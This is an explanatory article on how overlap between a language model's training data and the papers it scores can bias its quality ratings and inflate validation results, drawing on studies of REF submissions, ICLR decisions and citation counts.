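# Bias when language models score documents that were in their training data

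## How a document in the training data can affect the score a model gives it

A large language model learns to predict text by training on a very large number of web pages, books, computer programs and academic papers. Researchers and some conferences now also use these models as judges, which means asking them to give a document a score, a rank or an accept/reject decision. The document may be a journal article, a student essay or a report, and often it was public before the model's training ended. The model may therefore have been trained on the document, or on reviews and news stories about it. Overlap means that the document, or text about it, was in the judge's training data.

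Overlap between a model's training data and the documents it scores can cause two problems. The first is score bias, where the model scores a document it has seen differently from an unseen one of equal quality. The second is inflated validation, where a researcher checks the model's scores against known results, such as old conference decisions, and mistakes partial recall of those results for good judgement. The two are easy to confuse because they share a cause, but either can occur without the other.

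### Scoring from a title and an abstract

The UK grades its universities' research every few years in the Research Excellence Framework (REF), and the grades influence public funding. Thelwall and Yaghi (2024), in *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, gave the REF's marking rules to ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. A standing instruction told the model to act as an academic expert, defined originality, significance and rigour, and described four grades, from 1* for work "recognised nationally" to 4* for work that is "world-leading". They then sent the words "Score this journal article:" followed by the article's title and abstract. The model returned a few paragraphs of assessment that included a grade, nearly always a whole number. Answers vary from run to run, so Thelwall and Yaghi submitted every article 30 times and averaged the grades, which could give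 an article a score such as 2.87.

In zero-shot scoring, the model works from instructions alone, with no scored examples in the prompt and no training on the task. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) compares this with a few-shot prompt, which puts four articles and their scores before the one to be scored. Zero-shot scoring is still used at scale. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) used scores from three ChatGPT models for about 99,000 REF articles, all based on titles and abstracts.

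*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) describes a score of 3.05 as almost useless until somebody works out where it ranks among the scores of comparable articles. Overlap with the training data can bias that ranking if it raises the scores of some articles and not others. If it added the same amount to every score, the ranking would not change.

It is also unclear what judges base their scores on. They do about as well with the title and abstract as with the full paper, and sometimes better. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) concludes that the scores are pattern-based guesses, not genuine evaluations. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) suggests that the model compares the abstract with the quality definitions, perhaps helped by some wider knowledge of research or society. A judge that never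 sees the methods section must base its score on other information, which may include what it retained about the paper from training.

### How papers and opinions about them get into training data

Most commercial developers do not publish their training data, so the clearest information comes from open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Crawled web pages make up 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6%, and papers from the preprint server arXiv 0.86%. The arXiv share is 50.8 billion tokens, drawn from a pool of 21.4 billion, so the model trained on the average arXiv passage more than twice. The PDF crawl collected 238 million documents, of which 108 million remained after deduplication and filtering. A well-known paper could easily be in the mix as a PDF, as arXiv source and as an abstract on several web pages.

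Paywalls don't reliably keep papers out of training data. Chemistry World reported that the publisher Taylor & Francis sold Microsoft access to its research in an £8 million deal, and that Wiley made a similar agreement with an unnamed technology company.

Training data can also contain opinions about a paper. Several machine-learning conferences run their peer review on a public website, OpenReview, which holds submissions, reviews, authors' replies and final decisions. *OpenReview Should be Protected and Leveraged as a Community Asset for Research* (2025) argues that developers should make more use of this material, including for training. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is the most open of these conferences. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) notes that it keeps a public page for every paper, including rejected ones. Other researchers republish the reviews in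 datasets such as *ReviewArena*, which contains 51,529 papers and 196,099 reviews, and each dataset is another way the reviews could enter training data. Web crawls also pick up news coverage, press releases and blog posts about papers.

Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data is said to contain little or nothing. This date doesn't cleanly separate the documents a model has seen from those it hasn't, partly because sources can end at different times. In the Olmo 3 mix, the web pages and PDFs run to December 2024, while the arXiv source files stop in April 2023 and Wikipedia in March 2023. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's effective cutoff for a given source can also differ from the reported one, because new web crawls contain a lot of old material and the software that removes duplicates misses near-identical older copies.

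Direct tests of models' knowledge give similar results. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events and looked for dates at which the answers suddenly got worse. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, had two such dates, February 2023 and December 2024, with patchy knowledge in between. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a declared cutoff of July 2024, but its answers got worse in September 2023, and it gave September 2021 when asked for its cutoff. These questions were about news, and the same models may have different cutoffs for academic text.

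Training data can also include a document but not its reception. For example, data that ends in December 2024 can include papers under review for ICLR 2025 but not the decisions, which came out early the next year. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) makes a similar distinction for benchmarks. In text contamination, the training data contains only the test inputs, while in text-label contamination it also contains the right answers. When a model judges a paper, the paper corresponds to the test input and its reception corresponds to the right answer.

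Retrieval augmentation can also give a judge material from after its training cutoff. The system searches a collection when a request arrives and puts what it finds into the prompt. This doesn't change what the model learned in training.

### Recognition, text memorisation and outcome recall

"The model remembers this paper" can mean three things. Recognition, the weakest, means that the model can tell the document was in its training data, whether or not it can reproduce any of it. Text memorisation means that it can reproduce passages. Outcome recall means that it can recall what happened to the document, such as its decision, official score, citations, prizes or retraction. A model can have outcome recall without text memorisation, just as a person may know that a novel won the Booker Prize without having read it.

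Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, measured recognition, text memorisation and outcome recall in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which has a cutoff of December 2025. They used recall probes, which are separate questions to the judge about what it remembers of a document or its outcome. The papers included 200 submissions to ICLR. Given only a title, GPT-5.5 claimed to remember the decision for 30% of the 2025 papers and 7% of the 2026 papers, so its claims of familiarity followed the cutoff. When asked to continue abstracts from their titles, it produced text that shared almost no wording with the originals. The decisions it claimed to remember leaned towards "accept". With accepted and rejected papers weighted equally, it was right 44% of the time on the ICLR papers, which is no better than chance.

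A model may not recognize a document even if it was in the training data. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, an earlier open model, so they could confirm which facts its training data contained. For rare facts, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity reached 84%, while the model's own answers reached only 54%. The internal activity therefore held information that the answers did not show. Recall probes might likewise miss the trace left by a paper that appeared once in the training data. Whether such a faint trace could change a score is an open question.

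### Four routes from overlap to the score

The simplest way training on a paper can raise its score is by making its wording more predictable to the model, which doesn't require the model to know anything about the paper. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, based on the probability the model gives each token; predictable text has low perplexity. Training on a passage lowers its perplexity, and statistical tests of whether a text was in the training data, known as membership inference, often rely on that drop. If models used as judges also give higher marks to predictable text, a tendency noted in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026), then an abstract from the training data gets a small advantage for its wording alone. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes this tendency as equating quality with per-token likelihood.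 It discusses models that favour their own output, but a memorised abstract also has high per-token likelihood. This effect raises scores regardless of the paper's quality. A passage seen once among trillions of tokens probably gains very little, while one copied across hundreds of web pages could gain more.

Outcome recall can raise a score if the judge connects the title with a prize or thousands of citations, or lower it if the judge connects the title with a rejection, a failed replication or a retraction. The training data contains far more favorable outcomes than unfavorable ones, though. ICLR publishes its rejections, but Konan and colleagues found that three other machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and COLM, release few or none of theirs unless the authors choose to.

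Criticism in the training data could lower the score a model gives a paper, but this effect looks weak in practice, at least for retractions. Kousha and Thelwall review work in which ChatGPT wrote quality reports on retracted articles without mentioning the retraction, and other models mostly failed to identify high-profile retracted articles from their titles and abstracts.

An official score differs from other outcomes because it may be on the same scale as the score the judge has to give. Thelwall and Yaghi describe how official results from the REF could influence a model's score. The REF destroyed its scores for individual articles, but it published the results for each department and lists of the articles each university submitted. One of the articles Thelwall and Yaghi used was an Imperial College London study of nerve regrowth in rodents with spinal cord injuries. The model could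 match the abstract to a memorised copy of the paper, find the affiliation there, and connect it with Imperial's published results. It could also match the title to the REF's list, which would link the article to Imperial directly. Either way, the model's score would move towards the department's average, rising if that average were 3.5 and falling if it were 2.5.

They thought this unlikely because none of the model's reports mentioned an institution, and because an earlier study with private scores had given similarly positive results. The lack of mentions is weak evidence, since a model's written explanation may leave out what produced the score. The earlier study is better evidence, although it covered only 51 articles by a single author.

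Lastly, a judge's training data can affect its score for a paper even if the paper wasn't in that data. The judge may have been trained on many texts that present certain authors, universities or journals favorably, so prestigious names can raise a new paper's score and obscure ones can lower it. Kousha and Thelwall cite a controlled 2025 experiment by Howell and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4o mini gave identical manuscripts lower scores when they carried the name of a less prestigious institution. The prompt in that experiment included the name. When the prompt contains only a title and an abstract, the model has to recall the name or guess it from the topic, which is easier if the paper was in its training data.

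Correlations are poor evidence for this route. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) cites a regression in which ChatGPT scored articles higher if they came from certain countries or higher-impact journals. But these differences could reflect the quality of the articles, since some countries invest more in research and higher-impact journals may well publish better papers on average.

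Because the routes depend on different things, changing one feature of a test should affect them differently.

| Change to the test | Predictable wording | Remembered outcome | Remembered official score | Association with author, institution or venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the abstract but keep the title | Effect shrinks | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Use documents whose results never became public | No change | Effect disappears | Effect disappears | No change |
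| Use documents newer than the training data | Effect disappears | Effect disappears | Effect disappears, unless the score belongs to the department | Effect remains |
| Print a different institution on the document | No change | Little change, if the title gives the document away | May follow the new institution | Follows the new institution |

Each prediction is for one route in isolation. A famous paper is likely to have many copies, a prize, a high official grade and well-known authors, so all four routes can affect its score at once.

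### Measuring score bias

A simple model of the score separates what the judge should respond to from what it should ignore:

score = quality + *b* × exposure + error

Quality is the score the document deserves on the judge's scale. Exposure is the amount of relevant text in the training data. It can be measured crudely, as 1 for a seen document and 0 for an unseen one, or as a count of copies and mentions. The error term covers everything else, including variation from run to run. The coefficient *b* is the bias. If *b* is 0.2 on the REF's four-point scale and exposure is 0 or 1, then of two articles that both deserve 3.0, the seen one gets 3.2 on average and the unseen one 3.0. In a field where many articles score close to 3, a difference of 0.2 is enough to change their ranking.

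The difficulty is that nobody observes quality directly, and exposure is not handed out at random. Comparing average scores for seen and unseen documents gives

gap in scores = *b* + gap in quality

so a gap of 0.4 could be pure bias, or pure quality, or some of each. If the seen papers really are better by 0.3, the bias is only 0.1.

There is some evidence that the confounding is real. In *LLM-Metrics*, Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026) asked 17 models multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers. The models' recall of a paper correlated with its later citations at 0.15. For papers from 2024, which had almost no citations when the models' training ended, the correlation was 0.19, so the models cannot simply have been repeating citation counts. The questions about authors separated high-impact papers from the rest most clearly. *LLM-Metrics*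 presents recall as a possible new measure of research impact, but the correlation makes *b* harder to estimate, because the papers a model recalls best are also, slightly, the ones other researchers find most useful. The size of the quality gap cannot be inferred from a correlation of 0.15, since citations are only a rough proxy for quality.

A single *b* also averages together effects that run in opposite directions. Suppose outcome recall raises the scores of remembered prizewinners by 0.4 and lowers those of remembered rejects by 0.4. With equal numbers of each, the average effect of exposure is zero, and so is *b*, even though overlap has changed every one of those scores. An analyst who suspects outcome recall should estimate the effect separately for documents with good records and documents with bad ones.

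### Measuring inflated validation

Validation means running the judge on documents with known results and counting how often it agrees with them. Suppose the judge must say "accept" or "reject", and that when it recalls a decision it repeats it. Then

measured accuracy = *r* × *h* + (1 − *r*) × *a*

where *r* is the share of test papers whose outcome the model produces as a memory, rightly or wrongly, *h* is how often those memories are correct, and *a* is its accuracy when it has to judge.

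If *r* = 0.30, *h* = 0.95 and *a* = 0.62, the remembered papers contribute 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 and the judged ones 0.70 × 0.62 = 0.434, for a total of about 0.72. A developer would report 72% for a judge whose accuracy on new papers is 62%. If the memories are instead no better than chance (*h* = 0.50), the total is 0.15 + 0.434, or about 0.58, and the test understates the judge's accuracy on new papers. False recall lowers accuracy because the model replaces a judgement that is right 62% of the time with a memory that is right only half the time.

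Subtracting *a* from both sides makes the condition plain:

inflation = *r* × (*h* − *a*)

Memory inflates validation results only when it is more accurate than the model's judgement. A high *r* alone does not prove inflation, and the size of any inflation depends on how well the model would have judged without memory. This fits Cheng and colleagues' observation in their survey that test data can be in the training set without improving performance.

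In finance, the general problem is called look-ahead bias, which occurs when a prediction uses information about what happened later. For example, a trading rule will look good when tested on last year's prices if those prices were used to create it. Similarly, when a language model predicts whether a paper from two years ago was accepted, it may be using information about the decision from its training data.

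Measured values of *r* and *h* depend on which question the model is asked. For the ICLR 2025 papers, Konan and colleagues' title-only question gives *r* = 0.30 and *h* = 0.79, while their question using the first sentence after the abstract gives *r* = 0.52 and *h* = 0.54. With *a* kept at 0.62 for illustration, the formula yields about 0.67 from the first question and 0.58 from the second, so the same model's result on the same papers appears inflated by five points or deflated by four.

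The observed accuracy supports neither figure very well. GPT-5.5 judged 57% of the 2025 papers correctly when it had claimed to recall them under at least one question, and 70% when it had not, though the second group held only 18 papers. So a probe can indicate recall that doesn't affect the score. In the formula, *r* should be the share of papers on which the judge uses what it recalls, which a probe measures only indirectly.

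The formula also assumes that the remembered papers are as easy to judge as the others, which may be false. Konan and colleagues found decisions easiest to predict for papers that reviewers rated very high or very low, and people tend to write about outstanding papers. If the remembered papers are easy to judge, the judge would have got many of them right anyway, and *r* × (*h* − *a*) overstates what memory added.

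### When one problem occurs without the other

A model can't recall expert scores that were never public, but its own scores can still be very biased if it saw the documents in training. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) used 98 health research outputs that a university had graded internally, with scores and reports that never became public. A model could have seen the articles in training, and their familiar wording or well-known authors could raise its scores. Keeping the grades private doesn't fully protect the test either, because a model that remembers an article's journal or citation record has information that probably correlates with the grade. Validation can also miss bias when the model has seen every document in the test about equally often. All the scores rise together and the ranking stays the same, so a correlation with expert scores doesn't reveal the bias.

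The reverse can happen when the remembered decisions are balanced. Suppose the judge correctly remembers the decisions for 30 of 100 accepted papers and 30 of 100 rejected papers. It raises the scores of the 30 accepted papers and lowers those of the 30 rejected papers by the same amount. Seen papers then score no higher on average than unseen papers of equal quality, so *b* is zero, but the measured accuracy is well above what the judge would achieve without remembering any decisions.

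Which problem matters more depends on the use. A conference that uses a model to judge this year's submissions will be scoring papers that weren't in the model's training data. For those papers *r* is close to zero, and the 72% from the worked example falls back to 62%. The bias *b* matters more to an appointments committee that ranks candidates by their publications, because the committee compares papers from five years ago with papers from last month, and a positive *b* favours candidates who published before the training data was collected.

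## Correlations between model scores and outcomes that are already public

Most of the evidence that language models can score research comes from correlations. A researcher collects documents with known official scores or citation counts, asks a model to score them, and checks whether the two sets of numbers rank the documents in a similar order. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means there is no relation.

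A high correlation shows that the model's scores contain information about the outcome, but not where the information came from. The model may have found it in the document, remembered the outcome, or associated the document with a well-known university or author. If a model repeats a recalled score for some documents and judges the rest, the earlier formula for accuracy also works approximately for correlations:

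measured correlation ≈ *r* × *h* + (1 − *r*) × *a*

Here *r* is again the share of documents whose outcomes the model recalls, but *h* is now the correlation among those documents and *a* is the correlation among the documents it judges. The formula assumes that the two groups have similar averages and a similar spread of scores. If *a* is 0.5, perfect recall of one document in five raises the measured correlation to 0.6.

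### Environment statements with published scores

The risk of recall is clearest when the documents and their scores are both online. For REF2021, the most recent UK research assessment, each department submitted an environment statement describing its strategy, staff, funding, facilities and partnerships. Expert panels scored these on a scale up to 4*, and the scores made up 15% of a department's overall result. The REF website publishes the statements as PDFs, along with the percentage of each department's environment that reached each level.

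For *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd gave ChatGPT 4o-mini 1,872 of these statements and almost the same marking rules that the panels had used. They told the model to act as a "very strict academic expert", allowed half points, and averaged five scores for each statement. The averages correlated moderately to strongly with the official results in 32 of 34 fields, all except Classics, which had only 17 departments, and Clinical Medicine. The rank correlation was above 0.7 in 14 fields and between 0.6 and 0.7 in another 13.

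In one field, communication, media and library studies, they also tried newer models on all 58 statements. ChatGPT 5's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the official ones, compared with 0.68 for 4o-mini and 0.67 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5 may simply be a better judge. Better recall could also explain the gap, but if ChatGPT 5 judged no better than 4o-mini, the formula implies that it would have had to recall the scores of about 24 of the 58 departments perfectly (*r* = 0.41, *h* = 1, *a* = 0.68).

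The size of the gap is uncertain too. With 58 departments, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.70 to 0.88 for ChatGPT 5 and 0.51 to 0.80 for 4o-mini. The researchers also used 4o-mini through its API but ChatGPT 5 on its website, where it can search the internet, and they don't mention turning search off. A search could have found REF results that the model had never memorised.

Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd think it unlikely that ChatGPT recalled the official scores. The REF presents them in charts and a large spreadsheet, whereas models learn mainly from ordinary text and from repeated exposure to related information. A model could easily identify a statement's university and field, but it would also have to connect the statement with the right figures in a source that might have appeared only once in its training data. They consider it more plausible that publicity affected ChatGPT's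 scores. For example, a King's College London web page announces that its Clinical Medicine environment was 100% 4*. A model could learn to associate high quality with universities that advertise such results, or with prestigious universities in general, and apply that association even when told to score only the statement.

Clinical Medicine provides some evidence against recall. ChatGPT 4o-mini gave the top score to 23 of the 31 departments, while the panel gave it to only 4. If the model had been recalling the results, its scores should have separated the departments better. ChatGPT 5.1 did no better in a retest, where the rank correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. However, the researchers chose this field for the retest because its correlation was low, so the result provides little evidence about recall in the fields where the correlation was high.

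The text of the statements alone could explain correlations of this size, without any role for memory. Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd cite an analysis by Inglis and colleagues of 1,888 REF2021 statements, in which the topics of the statements explained about 59% of the variation in panel scores, equivalent to a correlation of 0.77. The comparison favours this explanation, because Inglis and colleagues fitted their analysis to the known scores and ChatGPT was given none. ChatGPT 5's written reports also refer to information in the text. It named research income as a weakness for all 29 statements that it gave an average of 3.5 or less, usually quoting the amount.

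Prestige could still raise the correlation if the experts are biased as well. Pinar and Unlu analysed the previous REF and found that members of the Russell Group, an association of large research universities, tended to get higher environment scores even after allowing for income and size. If panels and models both favour famous universities, their scores will agree more closely even though neither has judged the statements any better. Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd say that the agreement supports both sets of scores only if they are independent.

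### Journal articles with departmental averages

Journal articles carry less risk of direct recall because the REF never published scores for individual articles. Researchers use the submitting department's average score instead. *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations with research quality?* (Thelwall, 2025) did this for 107,212 articles from REF2021. ChatGPT 4o and 4o-mini scored each article five times from its title and abstract. ChatGPT 4o's average scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the departmental averages, compared with 0.22 for citation rates. The correlation for ChatGPT 4o was positive in 33 of 34 fields and statistically significant in 31.

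A departmental average is a rough benchmark because it gives every article from a department the same value, whatever the article's quality. Even a perfect judge's scores for individual articles would therefore correlate imperfectly with it. Thelwall had private access to the experts' article scores before the REF destroyed them, and he calculated how closely they correlated with the departmental averages in each field. These correlations set a ceiling for any judge that responds only to the quality of each article. A model that had memorized the departments' results could exceed the ceiling, because it would be recalling the benchmark.

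The correlation for ChatGPT 4o exceeded the ceiling in one field. Unless this was chance, something besides the quality of individual articles must have influenced its scores there. Thelwall suggests that strong departments may specialise in topics that ChatGPT scores highly. The correlation would also rise if ChatGPT remembered departmental results. In the other 33 fields the correlations stayed below the ceiling, which is evidence against widespread, accurate recall, but recall could still have moved scores slightly towards the departmental average.

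*In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality* (Thelwall, 2026), a later version of the study, adds ChatGPT-5 mini and reports correlations of up to 0.905 for departmental averages. Averaging many articles cancels much of the error in individual scores, which raises the correlation whether or not the model has memorised anything. But averaging doesn't cancel the error if a model scores everything from a famous department slightly too high. The 0.905 correlation could therefore reflect good judgement, prestige bias, or both.

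Unpublished scores allow a cleaner comparison because ChatGPT could not have seen them. In the field that includes library and information studies, its scores had a correlation of 0.66 with one author's unpublished scores for 51 of his own articles, but only about 0.2 with the public departmental averages. If the agreement came mainly from memory of public results, the correlation with the public averages should have been the higher of the two. The two correlations aren't strictly comparable, since departmental averaging weakens a correlation and the 51 articles may have varied more in quality. Still, the first shows that ChatGPT can agree with an expert without having seen his scores.

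### What models remember and which papers get cited

Citation counts are the other common benchmark. A model can't recall citations made after its training ended, but what it learned in training may still help it predict them. *LLM-Metrics*, the study that tested 17 models with questions about 549 computer science papers, shows how this can happen.

Shen and colleagues gave each model 10,180 multiple-choice questions, or about 18 per paper. A correct answer earned 1 point, ruling out some of the wrong options earned 0.5, and a refusal, wrong answer or made-up answer earned 0. A model's memory score for a paper was its average over the questions about that paper, and the overall score was the median across the 17 models. Scores typically averaged 0.35 to 0.40, whereas guessing among the four or five options would give 0.20 to 0.25. The model whose scores best predicted citations was a small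 Llama model from Meta. Its average rose from 0.32 for uncited papers to 0.42 for papers with at least 500 citations.

Shen and colleagues attribute the overall correlation of 0.15 between memory and citations to the attention papers receive. They argue that widely discussed papers appear more often in training data, so models remember them better, and that the same attention later brings citations. Their main evidence is that the correlation was 0.19 for papers from 2024, whose citations came too late for the models to memorise, but only 0.06 for papers from 2023.

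The gap between the two years' correlations may be due to chance. With 415 papers from 2023 and 134 from 2024, a gap this large would arise nearly one time in five even if the true correlations were equal. The overall correlation of 0.15 is also higher than the average of the yearly correlations weighted by number of papers, which is about 0.09, so part of it probably reflects a difference between the years. The 2023 papers had more time both to enter training data and to collect citations, which would create a correlation even if memory did not predict citations among papers of the same age.

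Some of the questions may not have measured memory of the paper. The example title question asks which option is the title of a paper and includes that title in the question. If the real questions followed this format, a model could answer by matching the words. The author questions, which separated highly cited papers from the rest most clearly, used prominent researchers in the same field as wrong options. A model that had never seen any of the papers could pick the most familiar name each time, and it would do well on papers by famous authors and badly on papers by unknown ones. Famous authors also attract more citations, so the model's scores would still predict citations.

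Familiarity with authors could also explain why the method works on very recent papers. Five of the 17 models had training cutoffs in May or June 2024, so their training data can't include papers that first appeared in the second half of that year, but it could include information about their authors. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may partly reflect authors' visibility rather than the papers' merit.

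*LLM-Metrics* identifies a source of predictive information that doesn't depend on reading the paper well. This matters for models used as judges, although the study did not ask its models to judge quality. If a judge's scores predict citations that arrived after its training, the judge can't have recalled the counts, but it may still have relied on the authors' reputation.

### Reviews that tracked citations better than reviewers' scores

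Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, compared models with human reviewers on 28,033 papers from 2017 to 2023, most of them submitted to the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. Nine models with downloadable weights read the full text and rated each paper from 1 to 10. Their average ratings, between 7.6 and 9.0, were much higher than the reviewers'. When five of the models rated the ideas from titles, abstracts and keywords, none had a rank correlation above 0.153 with the reviewers' scores.

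The best result came from comparing ratings with citations in the five years after publication. Scores from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a correlation of 0.21 with these counts, compared with 0.14 for the human scores. The model was also slightly better than the reviewers at picking out papers in the top 1% of their field by citations. Given one such paper and one other, it would rate the top paper higher about 60% of the time, compared with 57% for the reviewers. Akella and colleagues suggest that models may respond to features that are more common in highly cited papers, such as clear writing, broad use of the literature and fashionable topics.

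Recall could produce the same pattern. Many of the citations came after the reviews but before the model's training ended. For a 2018 paper, the five-year citation count was complete by 2023, and gpt-oss-120b has a declared cutoff in mid-2024. A heavily cited paper appears in the text of hundreds or thousands of other papers, while its review scores may appear on a single web page. We would therefore expect a model that relied on memory to track citations better than review scores.

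The model could have benefited from hindsight without having memorised any of the papers. A reviewer in 2018 had to guess which research topics would become popular, but training data from 2024 shows which ones did, so a model trained on it can score a paper higher simply because of its topic. Searching the training data for the paper would not detect this look-ahead bias.

Some evidence also supports an explanation based on taste. Most of the models tended to give higher ratings to papers that combined earlier work in conventional ways, while the human reviewers tended to rate them lower. If conventional papers attract more citations in their first few years, this preference would improve the models' correlation with citations. The study does not test recall, hindsight and taste against one another, which would require papers published after the models were trained.

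The difference between 0.21 and 0.14 may not be reliable. In a follow-up test on the papers with citation data, Akella and colleagues had matched results from gpt-oss-120b for 339 papers. At that sample size, the 95% interval around 0.21 runs from about 0.11 to 0.31, which includes the human figure of 0.14.

The selection of papers may also have put the reviewers at a disadvantage. Akella and colleagues describe the sample as successful papers that reviewers had rated highly, successful papers that reviewers had missed, and highly rated papers that did not succeed. The sample leaves out papers that reviewers rated poorly and that later attracted few citations. The reviewers were right about those papers, so omitting them makes human scores look less informative.

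### Scores for older papers and retracted papers

Thelwall and Kurt (2024), in *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, found that older articles received lower scores from ChatGPT 4o-mini. The reverse might be expected if models simply gave higher scores to papers that appeared more often in their training data, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and discussion. The study used 117,650 articles published in 2003, 2008, 2013, 2018 and 2023, all from journals that had published in all five years, with the same number from each journal every year. ChatGPT scored each article once from its title and abstract.

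Average scores rose with publication year. Across 26 fields, the average went up in 101 of the 104 steps from one sampled year to the next. The trend remained after Thelwall and Kurt allowed for the length of titles and abstracts and the country of the first author. But it was small, with publication year explaining an average of 3.6% of the variation in scores within a field.

This is evidence against a strong and general preference for papers with a long public record. It doesn't exclude a weaker one, because another effect may have hidden it. Originality is part of the REF's definition of quality, and a model trained twenty years later can rate an idea that was new in 2003 as ordinary. This effect could be stronger for successful ideas, because they become more familiar as researchers adopt them. A paper's age is also an imperfect guide to its exposure, since recent papers may be more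 freely available online. Fame could still affect scores among papers from the same year, which a trend across years wouldn't reveal.

If ChatGPT were mainly recalling how often researchers had cited each paper, its scores should probably correlate better with citations for the oldest articles, whose reputations had had longest to settle. Averaged across fields, the correlations hardly changed, at 0.25 for articles from 2003, 0.23 for 2008, 0.24 for 2013 and 0.23 for 2018. This is only a partial check, because even the 2018 articles had had about five years to become known, so it would detect recall only if recall kept improving after that.

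Thelwall and Kurt recommend dividing each score by the average for articles from the same field and year. This removes any advantage that one year's articles have over another's, including any caused by exposure. It does not remove the advantage that a famous paper has over an obscure one from the same year.

Retracted papers test whether a model's scores reflect bad outcomes as well as good ones. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) chose 217 problematic articles that had received a lot of attention online. Some had been retracted, while others had drawn formal expressions of concern or criticism on sites such as PubPeer, where readers discuss published papers (Retraction Watch, *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*). ChatGPT 4o-mini evaluated each article 30 times. None of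 its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the articles received relatively high scores.

The researchers did not ask about retractions in the scoring prompt. Khedkar reports in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* that they followed up by asking ChatGPT whether particular claims from retracted articles were true. ChatGPT described the claims as true, partly true or consistent with research in almost two-thirds of its answers, and as false in only 1%. It therefore failed to mention the retractions not only because the prompt was about quality, but also because it either hadn't learned that the claims were unreliable or didn't use that information.

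These results are evidence against the idea that ChatGPT recalls a paper's reputation and adjusts the score to match. They are still consistent with attention of any kind raising scores, because all 217 articles were widely discussed and most scored well. To test this, the researchers would need to compare them with similar retracted articles that few people had noticed. If the widely discussed articles scored higher, attention would be the likely reason.

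### Poor results on hard questions

Some researchers argue indirectly that memory can't explain a model's results because the results aren't good enough. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *RPC-Bench*, which tests how well models understand research papers. They turned exchanges between reviewers and authors on OpenReview into questions, with answers that annotators checked against the final papers. The best model, GPT-5, scored 68.2% on a combined measure of correctness and completeness. The researchers reason that if the scores came mainly from memorisation, newer models would do steadily better. But GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5, and other newer models improved on some measures and declined on others.

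A score far below 100% shows that the model hasn't memorised everything, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from memory. By the accuracy formula from the previous section, a model that remembers the right answer to 20% of the questions and gets 60% of the rest right will score 68%, eight points above its real ability.

The uneven progress of newer models isn't strong evidence either. Models differ in how much they write, how readily they refuse and how their developers trained them to answer, and any of these differences can outweigh an increase in memorization. Larger models don't always do better on direct questions about papers, either. In *LLM-Metrics*, Google's Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters answered 17.7% of the questions correctly, and the 2-billion-parameter version answered 41.8%.

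In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to extract 21 pieces of information from each of 536 papers on simulations of COVID-19, and compared the answers with those of trained reviewers. GPT-5 agreed with the reviewers 82% of the time on average. Agreement was lowest (37%) when classifying the academic specialities of a paper's authors, and highest (98%) on factual matters such as whether a paper used a standard format to document its model. Cinar and colleagues acknowledge that the papers may have been in the training data, which they can't check. They doubt that memory was a major influence, partly because the models did worst on questions that require judgement, where memory would help least.

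But memory would also produce that pattern. A model that remembered facts from the papers would do well on the factual questions and gain little on the ones that require judgement. The same pattern would appear without memory, because factual questions are easier to answer from the text.

A better argument for both studies is that the models were given the full papers, so they had less need to recall answers they could read in the prompt. This makes memory a less likely explanation for their results than for the REF scores based on titles and abstracts, where the model has to fill in most of what the prompt leaves out about the article. Even with the full text, though, the model has to judge a paper's quality rather than look it up, and knowing that the paper became famous could still influence the score.

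## Asking the model what it remembers

Researchers can't tell from correlations whether a model remembered an outcome or worked it out from the document, so some use recall probes, which ask the model directly what it remembers. In the most detailed probe so far, GPT-5.5 did no better than chance on the ICLR decisions it claimed to remember. A follow-up test checked whether it judged papers more accurately when it recognised them, but the test was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

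### How a recall probe works

A researcher should run the probe in a fresh session with web search turned off, so that the model can't copy an answer from the earlier conversation or look one up. The session opens with a cue, which can be the paper's title, but a title alone provides little information. Adding the abstract makes the paper easier to recognise, but it also lets the model judge the abstract and present that judgement as a memory. The cue can also be a sentence from the body of the paper, to test whether the model recognises it. Multiple-choice questions get answers from models that would otherwise decline, though some of those answers will be lucky guesses.

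The question that follows can be about the outcome, facts such as the authors, or the text. Decisions are easy to mark, but a list of authors may be partly right. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that check citations, gave models a paper's title and year and asked for its authors and venue. It counted the paper as recalled if at least half of the different surnames on the real list and the model's list combined were on both. If a paper has four authors and the model names three of them and one stranger, the lists share three of five surnames, so the paper counts as recalled.

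For text, the usual measure is ROUGE-L. It depends on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has *L* words, the original has *m* and the model's version has *n*, then in the most common form

ROUGE-L = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*)

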